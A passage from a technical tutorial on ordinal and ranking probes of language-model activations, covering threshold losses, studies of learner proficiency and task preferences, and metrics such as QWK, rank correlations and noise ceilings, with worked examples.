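If the true level is 1, the score is on the wrong side of two thresholds. The all-threshold loss penalises both errors, while the immediate-threshold loss penalises only the one at the threshold nearest the true level. The number of thresholds on the wrong side of the score always equals the distance between the predicted and true levels, so the all-threshold loss is a surrogate for the average distance. Pedregosa and colleagues show that the immediate-threshold loss is a surrogate for the share of levels predicted wrongly. In both cases, they prove that minimising the surrogate also minimises the intended error, given unlimited data and a fully flexible model. A linear probe with shared thresholds is far from fully flexible, but they prove the result for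 this form with the logistic all-threshold and cumulative-link losses, under the proportional-odds assumption.

The same construction can approximate squared distance by multiplying the term for the threshold nearest the true level by 1, the next by 3 and the one after that by 5, since 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². Pedregosa and colleagues found that this version did better than ordinary least squares on seven of nine datasets.

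### What squared error and softmax assume

A probe trained with squared error on the level numbers can mislabel a level even when the activations order the levels perfectly. Suppose reviews at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 sit at positions 0, 1, 2 and 6 along one direction, with no noise. The best least-squares line predicts 1.47, 1.93, 2.39 and 4.22. These round to 1, 2, 2 and 4, so every level-3 review gets the wrong label. An ordinal probe can avoid all errors by placing its thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 4.

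Squared error and threshold losses also differ at the ends of the scale. On a five-star scale, squared error penalizes a prediction of 7 for a five-star review as much as a prediction of 3, so it pushes scores for the most enthusiastic reviews back towards 5. Threshold losses barely penalize a score far above the top threshold, so a rave can score higher than a merely favourable five-star review. But the labels don't distinguish raves from other five-star reviews, so scores beyond the top threshold may reflect only confidence, as with a yes/no classifier.

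A softmax classifier drops the order altogether. It learns one weight vector per level and sets

P(y = k) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j)

A softmax probe learns a separate weight vector for each level. With five levels and activations of 4,096 numbers, it has 20,480 weights, while an ordinal probe has 4,096 weights and four thresholds. The softmax probe doesn't use the order of the levels, so swapping the names of levels 2 and 5 would change only the names in the fit. It can represent an order if the data contain one, for instance by learning weight vectors that are evenly spaced multiples of a single direction. But it can do equally well if each level occupies its own unconnected region, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of a scale than an ordinal probe's accuracy.

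Rennie and Srebro's *Loss Functions for Preference Levels* introduced the names of the two threshold losses and compared these options on MovieLens, a collection of users' film ratings. The all-threshold loss, the immediate-threshold loss and a multi-class classifier all had average errors below 0.78 stars, with the all-threshold loss the lowest. Least squares had an average error of 1.33 stars. Unequal spacing alone can't explain an error that large, because always guessing three stars would give an average error of 1.2 if all five ratings were equally common. The comparison among the other three methods is therefore more informative.

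### Learner proficiency on familiar and unfamiliar corpora

The broadest comparison of these losses on language model activations uses essays by language learners. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, predicted each writer's level on the Common European Framework of Reference, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. They merged C1 and C2 because C2 essays were rare, leaving five levels. Their 6,049 essays came from nine corpora in seven languages: Arabic, Czech, English, Estonian, German, Italian and Portuguese.

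They used seven embedding models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. An embedding model is a language model that developers have trained to summarise a text in one vector. Each essay followed a short instruction to assess its level, and the researchers took activations from every fifth layer. They used the final token in models with causal attention and the mean over tokens in the others. On these activations they trained five kinds of probe:

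- **Linear regression:** ridge regression on the level numbers, with the penalty fixed at 1.
- **Ordinal regression:** one direction with four learned thresholds. The paper describes a cumulative logistic model, but it names the software function LogisticAT, which mord's *API reference* lists as the all-threshold variant.
- **Logistic regression:** a softmax classifier over the five levels.
- **MLP regression and MLP classification:** nonlinear versions with one hidden layer, predicting either a number or a level.

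The baseline was boosted decision trees fitted to three surface features: essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

In the first test, each probe trained on a random 80% of the essays and predicted the scores of the other 20%. In the second, it predicted the scores of a corpus excluded from its training data. The main metric was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement that penalises each error by the square of its size. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The table gives the results for the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B at each probe's best layer.

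| Probe on Qwen3-4B | QWK, random split | QWK, held-out corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.672 | 0.404 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.696 | 0.426 |
| Logistic regression | 0.703 | 0.497 |
| MLP regression | 0.720 | 0.464 |
| MLP classification | 0.734 | 0.468 |

The ordinal probe beat the linear one by 0.024 on the random split and by 0.022 on held-out corpora. Both probes scored about 0.27 lower on held-out corpora than on the random split, a drop more than ten times the gap between them. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer scored best. Averaged over all layers, the ordinal probe's lead was 0.035 on the random split and 0.042 on held-out corpora.

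The ordinal loss has no consistent advantage in the other models either. The next table gives the QWK on held-out corpora, averaged over layers, and the size of each model's activations.

| Model | Numbers per activation | Linear regression | Ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 0.401 | 0.398 |
| E5-Large | 1,024 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 0.323 | 0.365 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 0.285 | 0.325 |
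| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.248 | 0.340 |
| Llama-8B | 4,096 | 0.279 | 0.382 |

The linear and ordinal probes perform equally well when activations have 1,024 numbers, and the ordinal probe does better when they have more. Overfitting is a more likely explanation than unequal spacing between proficiency levels, which should hurt the linear probe on every model because the essays and levels are the same. A ridge probe with 4,096 weights, an untuned penalty and between 4,700 and 5,800 training essays can easily overfit. On Qwen3-4B, the linear probe often predicted levels beyond the ends of the scale, particularly on held-out corpora and in later layers. The ordinal probe has as many weights, but its penalty is added to a different loss, so the same penalty setting may not shrink them equally. Tuning both penalties would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in loss.

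The table leaves out Gemma-0.3B because its published rows for ordinal and logistic regression are identical in all eight numbers, including a QWK of 0.632 on the random split and 0.439 on held-out corpora. Two probes with different losses and different numbers of weights are very unlikely to agree that closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The Llama-8B results also need caution because the ordinal and logistic rows have different QWK scores on the random split but identical values for macro-F1, which measures how well a probe predicts the exact level and gives rare and common levels equal weight.

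On the random split with Qwen3-4B, softmax logistic regression and ordinal regression had almost equal QWK scores, but softmax had the higher macro-F1, 0.549 against 0.455. This pattern is expected from the theory of these losses, since a classifier is trained to predict the exact level, while the all-threshold loss is designed to keep predictions close to it. On held-out corpora the difference in macro-F1 shrank to 0.014.

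Across all models, probes and layers, the average QWK fell from 0.587 to 0.379. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan call this a 37.9% drop, but the two averages imply about 35%. The surface baseline also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' average lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Greater complexity did not reliably improve scores. The best score on held-out corpora, 0.520, came from plain linear regression on E5-Large, one of the smaller models.

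Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned the peculiarities of each corpus, such as its language and topics, instead of a general scale of proficiency. A probe could guess the level well just by recognising the corpus, because 775 of the 806 essays in the Italian corpus are at A2 or B1, while 373 of the 488 in one of the English corpora are at B2 or above. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also mention essay-scoring probes that reached a QWK of about 0.67 on essay questions not seen in training, though all the writers were American students.

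Another explanation is that the direction transfers but the thresholds do not. The corpora differ in how their levels were assigned. Some use the average of three raters' judgements, one uses levels converted from a ranking by 37 crowdsourced judges, and one uses the course in which the student had enrolled. An essay labelled B1 in one corpus might therefore be labelled B2 in another, and QWK would fall even if the probe ordered the essays within the new corpus correctly. With the threshold model, one can test this by keeping w fixed, refitting only the four thresholds on a few labelled essays from the new corpus, and measuring how much of the loss disappears. Rennie and Srebro similarly propose separate thresholds for each user when predicting film ratings, because people use ratings differently.

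### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons avoid thresholds altogether. If a critic prefers review i's film to review j's, the probe only has to give i the higher score. The usual model is

P(i above j) = σ(w · h_i − w · h_j) = σ(w · (h_i − h_j))

and the pairwise logistic loss is −log of this probability. For scores of 2 and 0.5, the probability is 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the critic did prefer i and 1.70 if the critic preferred j. In practice this is yes/no logistic regression on differences between activations, with no constant, because any constant would cancel.

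This cancellation is useful when critics use stars differently, because comparing two reviews by the same critic doesn't require converting their ratings to a common scale. However, the probe has no fixed zero or cut-offs, so its scores can show which of two reviews is more positive, but not whether either is positive. Pedregosa and colleagues make the same distinction between ranking and ordinal regression. A ranking model can get every label wrong, for instance by adding a constant to each, and still incur no loss.

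The researcher's 4,000 training reviews form nearly eight million pairs, so she would normally train on a sample of them. She should split the reviews into training and test sets before forming pairs, so that no review appears in both sets.

Accuracy on pairs can also overstate how well a probe measures intensity if the probe only sorts inputs into groups. If half the reviews are favourable and half unfavourable, about half of all random pairs contain one of each. A probe that separates the groups perfectly but can't detect differences of degree within them will order those pairs correctly and get half of the rest right by chance, for an accuracy of about 75%. Testing on pairs from the same group removes this advantage.

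### Best-worst scaling

People find comparisons easier than ratings, but comparing every pair takes many judgments. Best-worst scaling reduces the number by showing annotators a few items at a time, usually four, and asking which has the most of the property and which has the least. If they pick A as the most positive and D as the least, we know the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. Jordan Louviere developed the method in 1991, according to *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), which used it to grade emotion in tweets.

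The simplest way to score an item is to subtract the number of times annotators chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A review that appeared in eight sets and was chosen five times as best and once as worst scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A ridge probe can use these scores as targets, or a pairwise probe can train directly on the five pairs in each set whose order is known from the best and worst choices.

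Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found that best-worst scaling produced more reliable labels of sentiment intensity than rating scales did. Annotators using rating scales disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers, and finer scales can make this worse. More reliable labels give a probe a better chance of detecting differences within a group.

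The scores do not become true distances, though, because they depend on which other items are in the collection. A mildly favourable review would score high among hostile reviews and low among raves. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a study of excessive praise by language models, converted best-worst scores linearly to a scale from 1 to 7 to compare them with a model's ratings. After the conversion, a 6 still means "more intense than most of the other examples", not a fixed amount of praise.

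### Predicting which tasks a model chooses

The comparisons can also come from a language model. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports experiments in which Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was repeatedly shown two tasks and asked to choose one and complete it. The 10,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and each appeared in about 15 comparisons.

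The first step was to give each task a utility μ such that

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the pairwise model above with a slightly different curve. Repeating the measurement gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals. The second step was to train a ridge probe to predict these utilities. Its input was the model's activation at layer 31 of 62 after reading a single task, with no choice in sight.

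On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with separately measured utilities. The probe predicted the preferred task in 77% of pairs, out of a possible maximum of about 87% because the utilities themselves were imperfect.

A probe could achieve much of this by recognising the type of task, since the model tended to choose mathematics and fiction and avoid harmful requests. The report therefore also tested probes on topics absent from training, and the correlation fell only to 0.82. A probe on Gemma's activations before instruction tuning reached 0.63, and one on vectors from a small text-embedding model reached 0.35. After a reader objected to the embedding model's size, the author tried a much larger one, which came close to 0.63, so the 0.35 understates how much can be predicted from the text alone.

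In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a later paper from the same project, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 6,000 tasks and 14 topics. The correlations for Gemma were 0.867 on new tasks and 0.834 on held-out topics. For Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model, they were 0.943 and 0.872. Both probes beat the stronger embedding baseline. But Gilg and colleagues pooled the predictions for all the held-out topics before computing the correlation, so placing harmful requests below mathematics raises it, as does ordering the tasks correctly within each topic.

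Tests that keep the task fixed provide stronger evidence. In the original report, adding an instruction such as "You hate cheese" changed both the model's choices and the probe's scores, and the two changes correlated at 0.95 on the tasks concerned. Another test changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character the model was playing either loved or disliked a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the matching task had the largest rise in score among 50 tasks. A probe that only recognised types of task would not respond this way, but this probe might still be detecting how well a task matches the prompt.

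The early evidence that this direction affects choices was weak. The report added the direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across 300 pairs of tasks on which the model had no firm preference, this shifted the probability of a choice by about 17 percentage points, while random directions had almost no effect. Gilg and colleagues obtained a far larger effect at layer 23, where the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 at the strongest negative setting to about 0.99 at the strongest positive one. They picked the endpoints of that range after looking at the results, so the exact size of the effect is exploratory. The choice of layer probably explains much of the improvement, since the effect peaked at layer 23 while prediction across topics peaked at layer 32. The same method produced no comparable effect on Qwen, even though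 the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's.

### Ranking without labels

Contrast-consistent ranking is meant to find a scale without using any ratings or comparisons. It extends contrast-consistent search, an earlier method for yes/no questions that finds a direction with a statement and its negation at opposite ends. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to lists of items to rank, such as countries by size.

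They first insert each item into a sentence such as "The size of China is ...", with a blank at the end, and record the activation at the blank. A linear probe followed by the σ function then gives each item a score between 0 and 1. For two items with scores a and b, one version of the loss is

min( max(0, a − b + m), max(0, b − a + m) )

where m is a margin. The loss is zero whenever the scores differ by at least m, in either direction. With m = 0.2, scores of 0.7 and 0.4 cost nothing, while 0.50 and 0.45 cost 0.15. Training therefore looks for a direction that spreads all the items apart. A second version works on triplets and requires one item to be clearly closer to a reference item than another is. A third uses one shared direction with several thresholds, much like an ordinal probe, and encourages each item to take a different rank.

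These losses do not specify size, so the method depends on the sentence making size the most prominent difference between the activations. Critics of contrast-consistent search have objected that it may find whichever feature is most salient, and the same could happen here. Stoehr and colleagues reply that their aim is to predict rankings well, which they can check against the true order.

Stoehr and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, including 38 lists of adjectives of increasing strength, 69 lists of facts and 805 sets of product reviews. With two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, it generally ranked items better than prompting the same model did, but the gap was narrower with the larger MPT-7B. The triplet version did best on average. In most of these tests, the probe was trained on the same list it then ranked. This is legitimate because training used no labels, but it is little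 evidence that the probe found a scale that holds across lists. When they trained on some lists and tested on others, the probes transferred best between similar lists, such as those of adjectives or reviews.

Training a probe without labels also doesn't establish which end of its scale means "more". Stoehr and colleagues count a ranking and its exact reverse as the same, and report whichever fits better. This raises the score expected by chance. If the better direction is chosen separately for each list of four items, random scores order 69% of pairs correctly on average, rather than 50%. To use such a probe in practice, a researcher would need at least one labelled comparison to orient the scale, and more to check that it measures the intended property.

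## Measuring how well a probe orders its inputs

Suppose a probe scores five reviews whose true ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 stars, and its predictions are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0. The probe orders the reviews correctly, but it gives the four-star review a 1.3, close to a one-star rating. Common measures of success range from −0.13 to 1 on these five predictions.

### Errors in stars

R² compares the probe with someone who always guesses the average rating ȳ:

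R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

The probe's errors are 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and 0, and their squares add up to 11.34. Always guessing three stars gives a squared error of 10. R² is therefore 1 − 11.34/10 = −0.13, so the probe does slightly worse than the constant guess. The four-star review contributes nearly two-thirds of the probe's squared error.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors:

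MAE = (1/n) Σ|y_i − ŷ_i|

The mean absolute error (MAE) is 1.08 stars for the probe and 1.2 for the constant guess, so the probe is slightly better by this measure. The measures rank the two differently because MAE gives large misses no extra weight.

MAE is easy to interpret, but it can make a probe look better than it is when the levels are unbalanced. If 80% of reviews have three stars and each of the other four ratings accounts for 5%, always guessing three gives an MAE of only 0.3 stars, although R² is 0. Averaging the errors within each level and then across levels raises the MAE to 1.2 stars.

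### Correlations of values and ranks

The Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and targets follow a straight line:

r = Σ(y_i − ȳ)(ŷ_i − m) / √(Σ(y_i − ȳ)² · Σ(ŷ_i − m)²)

where m is the average prediction. In the example this is 8.2/√(10 × 11.908) = 0.75. Adding a constant to every prediction, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves r unchanged. Its square, 0.56, is the R² that the probe would reach on these reviews after the best straight-line correction of its scores. The gap between 0.56 and −0.13 therefore comes from the wrong average and spread, and the rest of the shortfall comes from scatter or curvature.

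The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks, with tied items sharing their average rank. Both lists rank the reviews 1 to 5, so it equals 1. Any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't measure how fragile the order is. The first four predictions are only 0.1 apart, and a slightly different training sample might have changed their order.

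Kendall's tau looks at pairs of items. A pair is concordant if the probe orders it correctly and discordant if it reverses it. The tau-b version also allows for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_y)(C + D + T_ŷ))

C and D count the concordant and discordant pairs, T_y the pairs tied only in the targets, and T_ŷ the pairs tied only in the predictions. All ten pairs are concordant here, so tau-b is 1. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that, without ties, tau is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus one, so a probe that orders 90% of pairs correctly has a tau of 0.8. All reversed pairs count equally in tau, while Spearman's correlation falls more the further an item is out of place.

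The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation often makes little difference. When *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how well language models' accounts of themselves predict their behaviour, replaced Pearson with Spearman throughout its comparison, no method's average changed by more than 0.05. A large gap between the two, such as 1 against 0.75 here, is a reason to plot the predictions.

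### Ties

Rounding the five predictions to whole stars gives 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5. This ties six of the ten pairs and lowers Spearman from 1 to 0.71 and tau-b to 0.63. To measure order, a researcher should therefore compute rank correlations from the raw scores.

Ties in the targets are harder to avoid. If the probe gives every review a different score, it cannot match tied star ratings exactly. With a large test set and five equally common ratings, a probe that ranks every review above all reviews with fewer stars reaches a Spearman correlation of only 0.98 and a tau-b of only 0.89. If 80% of the reviews have three stars and 5% have each other rating, the maximum falls to 0.70 for Spearman and 0.59 for tau-b. In general, if p_k is the share of items at level k, the maximum is √(1 − Σp_k³) for Spearman and √(1 − Σp_k²) for tau-b. Correlations from datasets with different mixes of levels are therefore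 not directly comparable.

Common versions of Kendall's tau also give no credit for predicting a tie correctly. In an example from *Ties Matter* (2023), one automatic quality metric misjudged 1 of 15 pairs, counting ties, and another misjudged 6, but the first scored about the same as the second or worse on existing versions of tau. Dividing a metric's scores into coarse buckets could also raise its correlation considerably, but the results before and after were not comparable because fewer groups of items had a defined correlation afterward. A correlation is undefined when all predictions are equal, so researchers need a rule for such cases, which *Strangers to Themselves* counts as zero.

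### Agreement on ordered levels

QWK, the main metric in the learner-essay experiments, compares predicted levels with true levels, so the probe's scores must first become levels. The usual definition, which *DSBench* (2024) reproduces from an essay-scoring competition, is

QWK = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here N is the number of levels, and O_ij counts the items with true level i and predicted level j. E_ij is the count expected if the same predictions were matched to the items at random. It equals the number of items with true level i times the number with predicted level j, divided by the total number of items. For the rounded predictions, the squared distances sum to 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 0 = 14, and random matching would give an expected sum of 30, so QWK is 1 − 14/30 = 0.53.

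Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, blame this cumbersome definition for how little people understand the metric. An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

QWK = 2 Cov(y, ŷ) / (Var(y) + Var(ŷ) + (ȳ − m)²)

Like a correlation, QWK rises with the covariance, but it falls if the predictions have the wrong average or spread.

QWK also depends on the thresholds. Thresholds at 1.05, 1.15, 1.25 and 3 would put all five reviews at their correct levels and raise QWK from 0.53 to 1 without changing the read-out direction. Rozental and Fleischer (2018), in *Amobee at SemEval-2018 Task 1*, chose thresholds in a similar way. They predicted the sentiment of tweets on a continuous scale, then divided the scale into seven levels so as to maximize the Pearson correlation. Their system scored 0.843 on the continuous ratings and only slightly lower, 0.813,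 on the seven levels. Such thresholds must come from data outside the test set. Reporting the Spearman correlation of the raw scores beside QWK helps to show whether a low QWK comes from poor ordering or poor thresholds.

When levels are unbalanced, QWK exposes a probe that always predicts the most common level. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) notes that doing so in essay scoring can give an accuracy of 60% or more, but a kappa of 0. However, QWK becomes unstable when nearly all items share a level. Suppose 95 of 100 reviews have three stars and five have four stars, and a probe labels five of the three-star reviews as four-star and all the others as three-star. It is right 90% of the time and never more than one star out, yet its QWK is −0.05. If two of its five four-star labels were correct, QWK would rise to 0.37. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes this instability as the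 "kappa paradox". *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) notes that QWK also depends on how the scale is defined, and that its quadratic penalty may not reflect how serious an error is for the people using the scores.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. The ordinal version takes the distance between levels from how often raters use them. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives the squared distance between levels c and k as

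δ²(c, k) = (n_c + ... + n_k − (n_c + n_k)/2)²

where n_g is the number of ratings at level g and the sum runs over all levels from c to k. Treating the true and rounded ratings as two raters gives ten ratings: five 1s, one each of 2, 3 and 4, and two 5s. The distance is 3 between levels 1 and 2, but 1.5 between levels 4 and 5. The average disagreement is 10 within items and 16 by chance, so alpha is 1 − 10/16 = 0.38.

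Alpha is most useful for checking the target scores. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Social scientists commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.8, with 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Alpha is less suitable for scoring a probe, because it treats the probe as another rater, so the probe's own predictions change the distances between levels. In the example, level 1 is far from level 2 mainly because the probe predicted it so often.

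| Measure | Raw predictions | Rounded predictions | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | −0.13 | −0.40 | Whether errors are too high or too low |
| MAE | 1.08 | 1.20 | Whether the error is spread out or concentrated in a few items |
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.71 | The predictions' average and spread |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.71 | Everything except ranks |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.63 | How far out of order a reversed pair is |
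| QWK | – | 0.53 | Differences within a level |
| Ordinal alpha | – | 0.38 | The numbers attached to the levels |

### When the order is enough

A probe only needs to order its inputs correctly if the researcher wants to find the 100 most hostile comments in a collection or check that one draft is more formal than another. Order is also the appropriate standard for ordinal labels, because their spacing is unknown. In these cases Spearman's correlation or Kendall's tau-b is a suitable measure, although a high value may still come mostly from differences between groups.

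A probe's predictions need to be calibrated, meaning they can be taken at face value, when the number itself matters. Examples include estimating a birth year, removing every comment above a fixed level of toxicity, and comparing the average sentiment of two newspapers. If a probe scores one newspaper's articles half a point too high because of their style, it can have a perfect rank correlation within each newspaper and still get the comparison between them wrong.

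Even for the same property, the right standard for judging a probe can depend on how its output will be used. Sethu and colleagues point out that a video game that responds to a player's emotions mainly needs to detect changes, while the exact state matters more in a tutoring program. R² and MAE suit uses like the tutoring program.

A probe that orders items well but is poorly calibrated may be easy to correct. The researcher can fit a straight line, or any rising curve, from its scores to the true ratings on separate labelled data, though this can't correct a bad order. In the worked example, a straight line would raise R² to at most 0.56, while a suitable curve could raise it to 1.

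### The noise ceiling

So far the star ratings have counted as the truth. Human ratings contain errors, however, and these limit the correlation that even a perfect probe can reach. Suppose each observed rating is

y = t + e

where t is the true score, the average that a very large group of similar raters would give, and e is an error uncorrelated with it. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true scores:

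ρ = Var(t) / Var(y)

It is also the correlation to expect between two independent sets of such ratings, because the true scores are all that they share. Now take a probe that recovers t exactly. Its correlation with the observed ratings is

Cov(t, t + e) / √(Var(t) · Var(y)) = Var(t) / √(Var(t) · Var(y)) = √ρ

If the reliability is 0.64, the noise ceiling is √0.64 = 0.8. The ceiling for R² is 0.64, because the errors make up the other 36% of the variance.

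The maximum correlation a probe can reach with human ratings is the square root of their reliability. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, note that researchers often treat the reliability itself as the maximum. This makes probes look better than they are. If the reliability is 0.64, a probe with a correlation of 0.72 would seem to have reached 113% of the ceiling, when it has reached 90%. The square root also explains why a probe can correlate better with a human rater than a second human does. If two raters each have a reliability of 0.64, they correlate with each other at 0.64, while a perfect probe correlates with either of them at 0.8.

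If the probe's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, dividing its observed correlation by √ρ estimates its correlation with the true scores. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) applied this correction when comparing an image model with people's brain responses to urban scenes. The observed correlation was 0.390 and the reliability ρ was 0.732, so the corrected correlation was 0.390/√0.732 = 0.456. Only the brain data needed correcting, because the model always gives the same output for the same image.

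Retraining a probe can still change its predictions. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) therefore also measured how well the predictions of independently trained copies of a model agreed, and lowered the ceiling to √(human reliability × model reliability). With a human reliability of 0.64 and a model reliability of 0.9, the ceiling would be 0.76. This ceiling describes what a typical training run can achieve, but it is too lenient for judging one finished probe, because instability is part of that probe's error.

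The ceiling is also an expected value, so chance can push a result above it in a small test set. More importantly, the formula assumes the raters are interchangeable. If the same three critics rate every film and one of them loves westerns, a probe can learn that preference from the training ratings and predict part of the variation that the formula treats as error.

### Estimating reliability and adding raters

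The simplest way to estimate reliability is to split each item's raters into two random halves, average the ratings in each half and correlate the averages. The result is too low for the full panel, because each half has only half the raters. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If one rater has reliability ρ₁, averaging n raters leaves the true score unchanged and divides the error variance by n, so

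ρ_n = nρ₁ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ₁)

The urban-scene study's reliability of 0.73 comes from applying the formula with n = 2 to two halves that correlate at 0.578, which gives 1.156/1.578. The table shows how averaging more ratings raises the ceiling.

| Raters per item | Reliability and ceiling if ρ₁ = 0.30 | Reliability and ceiling if ρ₁ = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.55 | 0.64, 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.46, 0.68 | 0.78, 0.88 |
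| 4 | 0.63, 0.79 | 0.88, 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.77, 0.88 | 0.93, 0.97 |

The benefit of adding raters shrinks quickly, especially when single raters are already reliable. In *SCRIBE* (2026), the average of eight raters had a reliability of 0.72 to 0.84, depending on the condition. The ceilings on correlation with that average were therefore 0.85 to 0.92, although the Spearman-Brown formula implies a reliability of only 0.24 to 0.40 for a single rater.

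Many datasets have more ratings for some items than for others. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, handles this by estimating the error item by item:

ceiling = √(1 − (average of s_i² / m_i) / Var(y))

Here m_i is the number of ratings for item i, s_i² is their variance, and Var(y) is the variance of the items' average ratings. If Var(y) is 1 and the average of s_i²/m_i is 0.36, the ceiling is again 0.8. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

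To test the formula, Cumlin divided the raters in four datasets into two groups and used one group's ratings to predict how well the two groups would agree. For the MovieLens film ratings, the formula predicted a correlation of 0.719, and the actual correlation was 0.728. A standard reliability coefficient that assumes equal numbers of ratings gave 0.898. The formula was less accurate for one dataset of synthetic speech, where it predicted 0.269 and the actual correlation was 0.297.

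Maier and colleagues found that existing estimators can underestimate the ceiling, partly because they may count stable differences between people as noise. An estimate that is too low makes a probe look closer to perfect than it is, so a probe that scores near the estimated ceiling may still leave something to explain.

### A narrow range of targets

A probe's correlation can fall when the test items have more similar true levels, even if its errors stay the same size. In the learner essays that Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used, with the five proficiency levels numbered 1 to 5, the standard deviation of the levels is 1.10 across all nine corpora and 0.57 in the Italian corpus, where nearly all essays are at two neighbouring levels. If a probe predicted the true level plus a random error, and its correlation with the true levels were 0.80 across all the corpora, errors of the same size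 would give a correlation of 0.57 within the Italian corpus. R² would fall from 0.44 to −1.09, while MAE would not change.

This may explain part of the drop that Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan report on held-out corpora, because a single corpus usually has a narrower range than the mixture in their random split. Scoring the random-split probes separately within each corpus too would make the comparison fairer.

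A narrow range also lowers the noise ceiling, because the true scores vary less while the raters' errors stay the same. Cumlin compared a speech-quality model with human ratings of 2,500 clips. The correlation was 0.87 over all clips, where the ceiling was 0.95, but 0.39 on clips with bursty distortions, where the ceiling was 0.70. It fell from 92% of the ceiling to 56%, so noisy ratings do not explain the whole drop. The model's errors are not necessarily larger on those clips, because dividing by the ceiling corrects only for the raters' errors, and model errors of the same size lower the correlation more when the true scores vary less. Reporting MAE and the standard deviation of the targets for each subset would help to separate the explanations.

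### Splitting by source and choosing the layer

All these measures assume that the test items are new to the probe. As with Lei and Cooper's prompts about chemical elements, all reviews of one film should go in either the training set or the test set, though the same critic may still appear in both. Which items to keep together depends on the claim, so a probe meant for new critics should be tested on critics who were absent from training.

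In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) trained ordinal probes to predict how relevant a document is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Their 11,386 labelled query-document pairs came from only 54 queries, so they kept all the pairs for each query together in the training, validation or test data.

They chose both the layer and the penalty on the validation queries and used the test queries only once. For comparison, they also reported the score of whichever layer did best on the test queries. Choosing the layer this way is invalid, and across six models it raised QWK by 0.02 on average and by 0.037 at most. The inflation is small here because neighbouring layers perform similarly and the real signal is fairly strong, but it can be much larger when the signal is weak.

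### Shuffled targets

To run the random-label control that Barez and colleagues recommend, the researcher shuffles the training ratings among the reviews, repeats the whole procedure and scores the resulting probe on the test set. The correlation should be near zero. Doing this 1,000 times gives a range of chance correlations to compare with the real one.

The shuffled-label control has to include the choice of layer. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), yes/no probes predicted whether a model's answers to medical questions were correct. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the chance level of 0.5. But the best layer averaged 0.557 across four models and four writing styles, and reached 0.622 in one case. Probes with the real labels scored between 0.710 and 0.770, which is clearly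 better than chance, but by less than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

The shuffled-label control cannot establish that the probes read correctness rather than a spurious pattern, although the study presents this result as evidence that they do. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including confounds such as answer length, so a probe that relied entirely on length would also fall to chance. The control can detect an inflated baseline, for instance from picking the best of many layers.

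A more demanding control shuffles the ratings only within each source. If the sources are films, each film keeps its average rating, but the ratings no longer match individual reviews. If a probe trained on the shuffled ratings does nearly as well as the original probe, the original has mostly learned to tell the sources apart.

### Uncertainty

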